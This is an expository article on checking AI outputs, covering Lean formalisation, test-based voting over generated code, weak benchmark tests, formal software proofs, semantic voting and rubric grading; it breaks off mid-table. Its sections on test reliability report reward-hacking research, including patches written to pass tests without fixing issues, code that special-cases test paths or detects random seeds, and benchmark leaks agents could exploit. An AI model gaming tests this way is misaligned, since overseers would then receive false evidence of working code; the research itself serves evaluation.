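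Research papers are harder to translate than textbook exercises. *EconCSLib* (2026), a project that translates papers on economics and computation into Lean, calls comparing the formal statements with the originals its key bottleneck. One error found in the project was a Lean theorem that assumed a result the paper was supposed to prove. Reviewers see the original statement and the Lean statement side by side, along with a model's translation of the Lean back into ordinary mathematics. The model has not seen the paper, which might otherwise lead it to reproduce the intended claim instead of the one in the Lean code.

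Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a similar collection, also leaves people to verify that its statements are faithful. Avigad and colleagues oppose formalising all of mathematics as quickly as possible, partly because the work needs care, and they think such haste would probably do lasting damage. A wrong definition in a shared library affects every theorem that uses it, and the kernel will accept them all.

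A reviewer can also test the definitions on cases with known results. For VP ≠ VNP, the reviewer could prove in Lean that the formal permanent of a two-by-two table is the sum of the two products, and that the determinant belongs to the formal version of VP. If the definition of a calculation had left out multiplication, the proof about the determinant would fail. Formally verified software has the same problem, with a specification in place of the theorem.

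## Code, where tests stand in for the answer

Here are two Python programs that return how many whole numbers from 1 to *n* have an odd number of divisors.

```python
def count(n):
    total = 0
    for k in range(1, n + 1):
        divisors = [d for d in range(1, k + 1) if k % d == 0]
        if len(divisors) % 2 == 1:
            total += 1
    return total
```

```python
import math

def count(n):
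    return math.isqrt(n)
```

The longer program lists the divisors of every number up to *n*, and the shorter one counts the perfect squares with a rounded-down square root. Both are correct, but they would count as different answers in a vote that compared their text. Programs with almost identical text can also give different answers. Python's `range` stops one short of its second number, so changing `n + 1` to `n` in the longer program makes it skip *n* and give the wrong count whenever *n* is a perfect square.

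### Voting on behaviour

A vote can instead compare the programs' outputs. The developer runs every candidate on the same inputs, groups the candidates whose outputs all match, and returns any program from the largest group, without needing to know the right outputs.

Suppose a model writes six programs for the divisor task. A and B are the two above; C, D and E leave out *n*; and F does not treat 1 as a square.

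| Programs | Output for 10 | Output for 1,000 | Output for 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 3 | 31 | 6 |
| C, D, E | 3 | 31 | 5 |
| F | 2 | 30 | 5 |

The largest group is C, D and E, so the vote returns a program that is wrong for 36. If the developer had tried only 10 and 1,000, programs A to E would have formed one group, and a random pick from it would have been right two times in five. Adding 36 separates the right programs from the wrong ones, but there are more wrong ones. A developer who looks at the split can still see which input to work out by hand.

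AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for programming contests, grouped candidate programs that produced the same outputs. That year, Shi and colleagues proposed execution-based minimum Bayes risk selection, which returns the program whose outputs differ from those of the fewest other candidates. If two programs count as agreeing only when all their outputs match, that program always comes from the largest group.

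Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, added tests written by the same model that writes the programs. Each test pairs an input with an expected output. Programs that pass exactly the same tests form a group, and the group's score is

(number of programs in the group) × (number of tests they pass).

Suppose the model writes four tests for the divisor task: 10 should give 3, 1,000 should give 31, 36 should give 6, and 1 should give 1. A and B pass all four and score 2 × 4 = 8. C, D and E pass only the tests for 10 and 1,000 and score 3 × 2 = 6, so CodeT returns a correct program. But if the model also leaves out *n* when it writes the tests, they will require 5 for 36 and 0 for 1. A and B then score 4 while C, D and E score 12, so CodeT returns an incorrect program.

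Chen and colleagues assume that wrong answers scatter, which here means that two wrong programs rarely pass exactly the same tests by chance. The table compares their method with their own version of AlphaCode's grouping on two sets of short Python problems, with 100 programs per problem.

| Model and benchmark | Random program | Largest group | CodeT | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002, HumanEval | 47.0% | 55.1% | 65.8% | 92.1% |
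| code-davinci-002, MBPP | 58.1% | 62.0% | 67.7% | 84.5% |
| CodeGen 16B, HumanEval | 29.7% | 27.3% | 36.7% | 73.7% |
| CodeGen 16B, MBPP | 42.4% | 41.0% | 49.5% | 79.1% |

For CodeGen, the weaker model, picking a program from the largest group was slightly worse than picking one at random. Broken programs may often fail in the same way, for example by returning nothing, and so form large groups.

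Several 2026 papers build on this idea. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* groups programs by analysing them symbolically, which could separate programs that happen to agree on every sampled input. *DuET* votes on a test's expected output. Some votes come from running generated programs, and others from a model that works through pseudocode itself. *Consistency Meets Verification* uses CodeT's agreement to discard bad tests as well as bad programs. In *TDD-Agent*, the model writes its tests first and may revise both the tests and the program when they disagree. This lets it repair a faulty test, but a model that wrongly leaves out *n* could also change a correct 6 to a 5.

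All of these methods use a model's own output as evidence, so one misreading of the task can affect the programs, the pseudocode and the tests.

### What passing the tests establishes

Like a reference answer, tests written by people bring in information from outside the model. In SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, the model receives a repository (a project's code) and an issue (a report of a real problem). It submits a patch (a set of edits to the code). The grader then runs the project's existing tests and the new ones that came with the human fix.

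Such tests make repeated sampling useful. In *Large Language Monkeys*, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the issues in a smaller version of SWE-bench with one attempt per issue, and 56% with 250 attempts, where one passing patch was enough. Five attempts from this model fixed more issues than one from GPT-4o, for less than a third of the price. But these figures depend on the benchmark's own tests to identify successful patches. A developer with a new bug often has no test for it yet, and each further attempt is another chance for a wrong patch to pass.

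A test suite specifies the correct behaviour for only some inputs. *SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes coverage gaps, where no test runs the changed code, from semantic blind spots, where the tests run it but do not check enough of what it does. For the divisor task, a suite that tests only the inputs 10 and 1,000 runs every line of C but misses its fault.

*SWE-ABS* also describes passing the tests as necessary for a correct patch, but real test suites can reject correct patches. *Longtail-SWE* (2026) describes a task that required a program to accept text in a newer format as well as an older one. Three patches by Claude Opus 5.5 did this, but all three failed because a test required the older format. They passed unchanged after the benchmark's developers repaired the tests. On another task, the tests covered only five types of error and accepted a patch that mishandled others.

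### How often wrong patches pass

Two rates appear in the literature: the share of passing patches that are wrong, and the share of tasks whose tests would accept some wrong patch. The second is usually much higher, because it depends on what someone trying to cheat could submit.

*What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an analysis of three systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-screened tasks, which found that on average 7.8% of passing patches were wrong. Stronger tests give a higher figure. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the tests added by *SWE-ABS* rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches, or about 20%. Some of the rejected patches may have been correct, since new tests can also be too strict. Before that count, the *SWE-ABS* researchers had to revise or remove their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests depended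 on details of the reference patch.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured the share of hackable tasks among 49 from SWE-bench Verified. One model wrote patches meant to pass each task's tests without fixing the issue. Another model wrote a program that ran each passing patch and the correct patch on 6 to 12 inputs. The paper counted a task as hackable if at least one passing patch behaved differently from the correct one.

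| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Difference appears on a case the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown any of the correct patch | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The first version of the paper reported 28.6%, and others have quoted similar figures. But in three of the 14 tasks it counted as hackable, the attacker had passed the tests only by reproducing the correct fix. The revised figure is 22.4% (11 of 49 tasks), with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 36%, and the tasks come from only two projects. The right-hand column is a safer measure of real faults, because two good patches can differ on cases the issue doesn't cover.

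Models that are trying to fix the issue submit far fewer wrong patches than an attacker could. Rajan checked 1,344 passing patches from the leaderboard of a newer benchmark, DeepSWE, without human labels, and confirmed 12 (0.9%) as wrong. This is a lower bound because the method counted only errors that showed up when the code ran and that several model reviews agreed on.

### Repairing the tests

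OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, are broken. Common faults include tests that require details the task never mentions and tests that accept incomplete fixes. Yet the best models had reached 80.3%, which means they passed at least a third of the broken tasks if the 30% estimate is right. Weak tests could explain some of these passes. A model that had seen the original code in training could also supply details that the task left out.

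*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that the benchmark's developers then reviewed all 731 tasks, repaired or removed 480, and released 642. Rajan attacked 100 of the remaining tasks and still found 23 whose tests accepted a wrong patch. One of these patches was supposed to rewrite database queries but consisted of a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

A language model can write more tests, but those tests need checking too. In Rajan's repair experiment, 61.9% of the new tests that gave a pass or fail result failed on the correct patch. Some imported a file from the wrong place, and others asserted the opposite of the documented behaviour. A judge model assessed whether each test caught the wrong patch it was written for. Of the judge's 61 positive decisions that could be checked by running the code, 30 were wrong. When the judge was the only check, it reported 7 of 8 hackable tasks as repaired,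 but only one was.

Running the code avoids most of these errors. A new test should pass on the correct patch and fail on the wrong one. Rajan applied this rule to 324 wrong fixes in a public training set and obtained a valid test for 290 of them. The rule can still accept a test that is too strict, because a test tied to one correct patch will pass on that patch and fail on other correct ones. A developer with several correct patches that differ in design should run the test on all of them.

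*SWEPatchTest* (2026) evaluates test suites against 82,579 patches for 619 tasks. Rajan cites its finding that only 9.21% of suites written by language models both accepted the correct patches and rejected the incorrect ones. But the benchmark labels a patch correct if it passes the official tests, so a new suite would lose credit for catching a fault that those tests miss.

### Training on test results

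When training rewards solutions for passing tests, wrong patches that pass become examples for the model to imitate. Rajan looked for such patches in the data behind SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model fine-tuned on solutions that had passed their tests. Of 873 solutions, 19.4% behaved differently from the correct fix on a case described in the issue, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes. Two further model reviews put the range at 6.4% to 10.5%. Some of these solutions contained code specific to the test. One handled the exact path that the test checked as a special case, and another detected the test's random seeds and returned answers from a table. Others were ordinary mistakes, such as a module that loaded only 400 of the 589 required components.

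Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how much weak tests harm a model during reinforcement learning. The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP problems for 400 steps, with five repetitions. One group of runs used the original tests, about three per problem, as the reward, while the other used about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Everything else was the same. Zhang scored both groups on new problems using the larger kind of test suite.

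The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward than the larger suite. On the new problems, however, the models trained with the larger suite scored only 0.20 points higher, with an estimated plausible upper limit of 0.75. The weak tests therefore inflated the training score but had little measurable effect on ability.

Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger suite and found that 47.57% were definitely wrong. Most of the others had failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits, so counting every failure as a wrong program would have roughly doubled the number of errors. In about 12% of the groups of responses with at least one rewarded program, every rewarded program failed the larger suite, so all the positive advantage in those groups went to programs that were wrong or at least suspect.

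This result seems to conflict with the experiment by Egashira and colleagues, in which a verifier with one planted fault ruined a model's accuracy. The results probably differ because the model could exploit that fault on every problem by writing the word "python". Zhang's weak tests accepted different mistakes on different problems. Even on the problem where tests most often rewarded wrong code, the 55 wrong programs they rewarded were all different. Untrained models already made most of the same errors, and the errors did not become more common during training. Because there was no single trick to learn, the false rewards may have partly cancelled out, as unrelated errors did in Wilson and colleagues' study of wrong pseudo-labels.

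A coding agent that can search files and run commands has more opportunities to find a trick that works on every task. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run on many public and private task sets, during which the developers merged 305 fixes. One public set, SWE-Gym, left the correct fix in the repository's version history, where an agent could look it up. Another public set returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback. Zhang's small models wrote short functions and had no such leaks to exploit, so the reassuring result should not be extended to agents.

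If the tests stay hidden, a model cannot copy the expected outputs from them. Rajan attacked two sets of terminal tasks, Terminal-Bench 4.1 and Terminal-Bench-Science, and the only successful attacks came from a model that had read the tests. But hiding a weak test does not make it stronger. Program C passes the tests for 10 and 1,000 whether they are hidden or visible.

Developers can find the weak tests before training begins. Zhang drew 16 solutions per problem from the untrained model, ran them on the original and larger test suites, and measured the share of programs passing the original suite that failed the larger one. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false rewards given during training. On the problems this check flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the larger suite, compared with 2.1% on the others. The check requires a second, stronger suite, so it mainly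 helps a developer who can build one but can't practically run it throughout training.

### Proofs about programs

A proof can cover every input, including those a tester would not think of. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs that Claude wrote about 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. Press coverage often greatly overstated the results, describing them as proofs that the libraries are secure or free of bugs.

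In fuzzing, a small program feeds a library huge numbers of machine-generated inputs and watches for crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes a project that converted existing fuzz tests into formal specifications. Claude then wrote proofs about the compiled code that the processor runs, using Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. The proofs came to about 180 million lines. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

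EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that 239 test programs exit normally on any input smaller than 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. An assertion is a condition that a programmer has written into the code, so the proofs also cover any rule already written as an assertion. The guarantee holds in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. It does not cover parts of a library that the test programs never call, versions compiled for other processors, or places where the model differs from a real machine.

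The proofs also don't show that the output is right, except where an assertion checks it. None of the six divisor programs crashes on an ordinary input, so proving that they don't crash would not distinguish A from C. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) uses the term "logic bugs" for faults like C's, meaning behaviour that breaks the implicit rules of how the software should work, and notes that they rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. OpenNET reports a stronger result for one piece of code, the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression library, which Claude proved meets RFC 1950, the published standard for its data format.

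That proof was possible because somebody had written down what the code should do. For the divisor task, the specification could be that `count(n)` equals the number of *k* with 1 ≤ *k* ≤ *n* that have an odd number of divisors. A and B could be proved to meet it for every *n*, and the other four programs could not. But if the specification used *k* < *n* by mistake, it would be possible to prove C correct but not A.

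Writing for a company that sells formal verification, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from constructing proofs to choosing specifications and assumptions. Language models can also help write specifications. According to the abstract of a May 2026 paper, reproduced by ScienceToStartup, Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems in CLEVER, a Lean benchmark, although the benchmark's own check accepted only 81.3%. Even for these prepared problems, it was not always clear whether a specification was right. Most software has no published standard like zlib's, and its intended behaviour is spread across documentation, old discussions and the habits of its users.

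### What maintainers reject

Some requirements are hard to state as properties. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, points out that people using TLA+, a language for specifying software designs, need to state a property before they can verify it. Nobody has a formula for whether the next programmer will understand the code, or whether a design will be easy to extend.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how much such requirements matter. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 patches by five models from 2024 and 2025. Maintainers decide which changes go into a project. These four did not know whether a patch came from a person or a model, and METR told them to ignore missing tests.

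The reviewers also approved only 68% of 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% approval would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted. The models' average score was 24 percentage points lower under human review than under the tests.

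The maintainers rejected some patches because they did not fix the issue or broke other code, which better tests might have caught. They rejected others that worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions. The approval rate hardly changed from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, but many failures were now due to poor code quality alone rather than failed tests. A benchmark based only on tests would have shown a clear improvement.

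The models had one attempt and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to comments. METR expects that better prompting could solve many of the quality problems, and newer models may already do better. Maintainers approved only 68% of the human patches, all of which had already been accepted by the projects. This shows that maintainers can disagree about the same code, which limits how precise any such measure can be.

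Reviewers would disagree in the same way about the two correct divisor programs. Program B is much faster, but a reader who doesn't know the fact about perfect squares may wonder why a function that counts divisors takes a square root. A reviewer might ask for a comment, prefer the slower version for small inputs, or ask why the project needs the function. If the user wanted a list of the numbers but asked for a count by mistake, both programs would pass every test and satisfy the specification but be useless to the user.

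## Looking for agreement among open-ended texts

A model asked eight times why square numbers have an odd number of divisors will probably write eight different explanations. A voting program that compares them as strings gives each one vote, so the result depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Developers can compare pieces of code by what they do when run. Essays and summaries have no such behaviour, so later methods follow a suggestion from the original paper on voting and look for similar texts instead of identical ones.

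### Asking a model for the consensus

In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) had the model compare its own responses. The model writes eight responses, and a program numbers them and puts them into one prompt, with an instruction to select "the most consistent response based on majority consensus". The model replies with a number, and the program returns the response with that number.

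With Google's PaLM 2-L, this did about as well as ordinary voting on grade-school mathematics (90.2% compared with 90.4%). It also improved results on tasks where ordinary voting could not be used. On TruthfulQA, 817 questions that test whether models repeat human falsehoods, the share of truthful answers rose from 62.1% for a single answer to 67.7%. On summaries of government reports, the score on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with an expert's summary, rose from 38.8 to 40.2.

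Selecting the most detailed summary instead of the most consistent one raised that score further, to 42.4. Some of this gain may come from length, because the experts' summaries ran to about 500 words. Still, consensus was not the best criterion on this task, even though it helped. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the most consistent response is not necessarily the best. The method also produces no vote count, so a developer cannot use the winner's share of the votes to measure confidence.

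### Choosing the text closest to the rest

A program can also calculate the consensus. Minimum bayes risk decoding, a method best known from machine translation, scores every response against all the others and returns the one with the highest average. Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, write the score of response *y* as

(1/*N*) Σⱼ *u*(*y*, *y*ⱼ),

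where *N* is the number of responses and *u* measures how good *y* would be if *y*ⱼ were the reference answer. If *u* is 1 for identical final answers and 0 otherwise, the sum counts votes. Majority voting is therefore a special case, as *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) notes.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Voting*, take *u* from sentence embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a small model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings are supposed to get similar lists. The cosine between two embeddings is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction. Here are four invented explanations of why 36 has an odd number of divisors:

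- A: Divisors come in pairs, such as 4 and 9. But 6 pairs with itself, so the count is odd.
- B: Every divisor has a partner except the square root, which leaves an odd number.
- C: Divisors come in pairs, such as 4 and 9. But 6 pairs with itself, so the count is even.
- D: Lay 36 coins out in every possible rectangle. Turning each one on its side gives another, except for the square, so the total is odd.

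The similarities in the table are also invented.

| | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.85 | – | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.96 | 0.80 | – | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 | – | 0.47 |

A wins, which is reasonable. But the wrong answer, C, beats a correct one, B, because C copies nearly all of A's wording. D comes last by a wide margin, although a twelve-year-old might like it best.

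D's low score follows from the method. If every embedding *e* is scaled to length 1, then

(1/*N*) Σₖ *e*ⱼ · *e*ₖ = *e*ⱼ · *ē*,

where *ē* is the average of all the embeddings. The sum includes each text's similarity to itself, but that is always 1 and does not affect the ranking. So semantic voting returns the text closest in direction to the average text, and an unusual explanation loses however good it is.

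The mistake that helped C also occurs with real embeddings. In an example from *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), a widely used embedding model gave a sentence a similarity of 0.82 to its paraphrase and 0.94 to its negation. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes the same fault with "I go to school" and "I do not go to school", and *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) investigates a related weakness with numbers. A developer can test for this by changing one number or adding a "not" to a good response. If the embeddings place the altered text closer to the original than another good response is, they cannot be trusted to catch that kind of error.

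### Which tasks gain

Wu and colleagues compared several similarity measures on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 varied requests. GPT-4o judged each chosen answer against one written by GPT-4. The table shows the average change in win rate for five Llama models, relative to always picking the most probable token at each step.

| How the program chose among 30 responses | Change in win rate |
|---|---|
| Similarity of embeddings | −1.4 points |
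| Shared words (ROUGE) | +1.3 points |
| Similarity of words in context (BERTScore) | +1.5 points |
| Judge model scores each response alone | +1.7 points |
| Judge model scores each response against the others | +3.6 points |

Using embeddings to choose a response did worse than not choosing at all. Wu and colleagues suspect that embeddings miss fine differences between texts on the same subject. The judge model did best, but it achieved nearly half of its gain without comparing responses, so agreement added only about 1.9 points. The judge also had to make 870 comparisons per request, because it scored each of the 30 responses against the other 29.

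Embeddings do better on translation and summaries, where the source text limits what a good response can contain. *Semantic Voting* uses them to train models without reference answers. The model writes 64 responses to each input, and a program groups them by their embeddings and keeps only the largest group. The program then picks the two responses with the highest and lowest average similarity to the rest of that group, and training makes the model prefer the first.

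Among the four explanations, the grouping would probably remove D. The averages would then be 0.905 for A, 0.880 for C and 0.825 for B. The model would learn to prefer A to B, although both are correct, and would learn nothing about the mistake in C.

Despite such flaws, the method improved nearly every combination of model and task. Qwen-7B's translations from German rose from 16.4 to 20.2 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, and its news summaries rose from 16.4 to 20.7 on ROUGE-L. Llama-8B started higher and gained much less. Its score rose from 20.2 to 20.8 on German and barely rose on the news. Two other ways of training without reference answers, which relied on the model's own grades or its confidence, sometimes produced larger gains but sometimes ruined a model.

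Since even random rewards can improve some models, the researchers also reversed the same pairs, training the model to prefer the less typical response. This nearly always left the model worse than before training, which is good evidence that typicality carries some information about quality on these tasks.

A translation's similarity to the others is only a weak indicator of its quality. The researchers compared the ranking by similarity with a ranking by a model trained to assess translations. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was between 0.10 and 0.24 for two models and four languages. Ignoring ties, the assessment model also ranked the more typical of two translations higher in only 55% to 62% of pairs. Training can still work with such weak labels, presumably because their errors partly cancel over many examples. Training also made the responses more alike. A measure of how widely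 Qwen-7B's embeddings were spread fell by 11% to 21%.

### Finding the majority without finding the truth

*Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (Oh and Lee, 2026) introduces better embeddings for this purpose. The method adds six special tokens to the end of each response and trains only those tokens, so that responses with the same answer get similar embeddings and responses with different answers do not. This adds less than 1% to the running time. The method performed about as well as ordinary voting on short answers, and its gains on longer ones were small. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the ROUGE-L score for news summaries rose from 20.8 to 21.3.

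They also had GPT-4.1 identify the largest group of equivalent answers, and measured how often each method chose an answer from that group. Comparing this rate with the share of truthful answers directly tests whether consensus helps. The table shows averages over three models on TruthfulQA, with ten responses per question.

| Method | Picks the most common answer | Picks a truthful answer |
|---|---|---|
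| Single response | 74.9% | 43.8% |
| Word overlap | 77.6% | 45.4% |
| Universal Self-Consistency | 81.3% | 46.0% |
| Oh and Lee's embeddings | 93.7% | 45.7% |

Oh and Lee's method was much better at finding the majority answer, but its answers were no more truthful than those of Universal Self-Consistency. TruthfulQA is hard for any voting method because the most common answer can easily be a popular falsehood. The results also suggest that the model doesn't follow the Universal Self-Consistency prompt, since it picked the majority answer only six points more often than a random choice would. Oh and Lee think that Universal Self-Consistency sometimes succeeds because the model reasons its way to a better answer than the majority one.

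### Typical writing and good writing

Good essays on the same question can reach different conclusions, unlike correct solutions to a mathematics problem, so the most common conclusion mainly reflects a model's tendencies.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses, trains in 4.1%, glaciers in 2.9% and calligraphers in 2.7%. Some responses offered several metaphors. A majority vote would select the river, a comparison that goes back to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus. That answer isn't wrong, but it wouldn't suit someone who asked for a fresh image.

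Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argued in *Artificial Hivemind* that language models give strikingly uniform responses to open-ended requests. They sampled 50 responses from each model to each of 100 requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page. Including different models may therefore add little variety to a vote on writing.

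Schaeffer and colleagues object that these figures need a fairer comparison. Responses to unrelated requests have a similarity of about 0.11, so any two texts on the same subject look alike when measured against them. Two responses to the same request have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. In *Artificial Hivemind*, 61.2% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Some sameness therefore remains, but less than the original comparison suggested. Nobody has measured how varied people's responses to the same requests would be. Schaeffer and colleagues tried on a small scale, but suspected that most of the responses they received came from language models.

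Their objection also weakens semantic voting. If a river and a thief can score above 0.7, a high average similarity does not show that the texts share an idea. The consensus also depends on how the prompt is worded. When it told the models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, the share of classifiable responses that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%.

Choosing the text most similar to the rest sometimes selects one that represents no group of responses well. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) gives the example of a customer whose router keeps losing its connection. The prompt asks for either repair steps or an email requesting a replacement, but not both. Among six responses, minimum Bayes risk decoding chose the only one that mixed the two, because it resembled both groups. In tests on 3,000 constructed sets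 of responses, the chosen response was the best representative of its own group only 36% or 48% of the time, depending on the similarity measure. Giving more weight to similarity within a group fixes much of this, and it raised win rates on one benchmark by up to 13.7 points. It still favours the larger group, even when the customer needs the other format.

In Wu and colleagues' results, creative writing was among the types of request that gained most from choosing the consensus response, which counts against any claim that typical writing is always worse. But one judge model chose the responses and another decided which ones won, and both may be biased toward competent, conventional writing. The responses were also sampled at a temperature of 0.3, so many were probably versions of the same draft, and choosing the most central one can avoid a bad version without finding an original one.

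### Agreement as a test for invented facts

Agreement is more useful for detecting whether a model has made something up. Facts a model has learned tend to recur across samples, whereas invented details often change. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses this difference to flag unreliable answers.

They sample ten answers to a question and group those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be true as well. A language model makes this judgement with the question in view, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as equivalent. Explanations A and C would not, because an odd count does not entail an even one. If *P*(*c*) is the probability of group *c*, the semantic entropy is

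−Σ *P*(*c*) ln *P*(*c*).

In the simplest version, *P*(*c*) is the group's share of the samples. The entropy is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing, 0.69 if they split evenly into two groups, and 2.30 if all ten differ in meaning. A high value is a warning that the model may be inventing its answer.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Semantic entropy was lower for a right answer than for a wrong one in 79% of comparisons, compared with 69% for an entropy based on exact wording. In one failure, the model gave the launch of a television service as "1 October 1998" in some samples and "1998" in others. The method grouped these separately, as if they disagreed, because the year does not entail the full date, even though the full date entails the year.

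Entire essays almost never entail each other, so we have to divide long texts into single facts to compare them. *Integrative Decoding* (2024) gives the example "Harry was born in London in 1980", which contains two facts. If ten biographies agree on London but give six different years, we can probably trust the place but not the year.

*Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations* (2024) builds a new answer from such votes. It splits every response into sentences, groups similar sentences, and merges the groups that are large enough into one text. Unlike methods that pick a single response, this can combine correct facts from several. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) uses the group sizes to score whole responses for training, on the hypothesis that information is more factual when it appears more often.

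Under that hypothesis, a text that omits a fact counts as evidence against it. If only two of ten biographies mention that Harry played the cello, the detail may be invented, or the other eight may simply have left it out. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this problem by turning each claim into questions, such as which instrument Harry played, and asking the model to answer each one three more times, so that every new sample has to address the claim. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people, this method identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

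This works only if the questions have definite answers. *Quality Control for Crowd Workers and for Language Models*, which scores people's written answers by how similar they are, likewise restricts its method to factual questions with a single correct answer. A program could check the dates and names in an essay this way, but not whether its argument is persuasive.

Semantic entropy also does not detect a mistake that the model makes every time. Farquhar and colleagues limit their claim to answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. If a model learned the wrong birth year for Harry and always repeats it, the semantic entropy is zero.

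## Judge models and rubrics for work with no single right answer

Developers use another language model to judge whether an argument is persuasive or whether advice suits the person who asked for it. Their methods differ mainly in how much human judgement they provide to that model in advance.

Methods for grading open-ended work differ in how much judgement is written down in advance. At one extreme, the judge model follows only a general instruction, such as to rate the response from 1 to 10, so what counts as a 7 depends on the judge's own training. Pairwise comparison avoids that problem by asking the judge which of two responses is better, often under guidelines that developers have tuned on pairs ranked by people, but it doesn't show whether either response is good. A rubric lists what a good response to a particular question should contain, with a weight for each item. An expert's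 complete answer records the most judgement, and some recent methods use it without a judge, by measuring the probability that the model in training assigns to the expert's words.

### Grading an answer against a rubric

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram patient with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (a measure of dissolved ions), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly can harm the patient.

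Suppose a model writes two replies. Reply A works through the formula, gets 780 and recommends giving all of it within four hours. Reply B recommends about 150 mEq over four hours and explains that a faster correction is dangerous, but shows no calculation. The table shows how both score on four criteria from the published rubric.

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies and applies the formula | 5 | met | not met |
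| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 | not met | met |
| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | 4 | not met | met |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 3 | met | not met |
| Score | 17 | 8/17 = 47% | 9/17 = 53% |

The score follows the formula

*r* = Σⱼ *wⱼcⱼ* / Σⱼ *wⱼ*,

where *wⱼ* is the weight of criterion *j*, and *cⱼ* is 1 if the judge finds that the response meets it and 0 otherwise. If the rubric has only one criterion, that the final answer equals the reference answer, then *r* is 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Exact answer matching is therefore the simplest possible rubric.

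Reply A would give the patient five times the recommended dose, yet it scores only six points less than B. The full rubric has three more items: 3 points for using the patient's details, 2 points for interpreting one of the blood results, and a 1-point penalty for recommending the full dose without a warning. If A earns both rewards and B earns neither, A wins by 12 points to 9 despite the penalty. With the simpler weights that Gunjal and colleagues used in training, the two replies score about the same.

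### Training on rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models use reference answers to write rubrics for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. They then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For comparison, they trained the same model on the judge's ratings from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Compared with that model, the best rubric method produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and up to 7% on GPQA Diamond. In the best method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score, which worked better than adding up the rubric's weights.

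A smaller experiment separated the effect of the rubric from the effect of the expert's answer. It used 3,500 HealthBench questions for training and 1,000 for testing.

| Source of training | Score |
|---|---|
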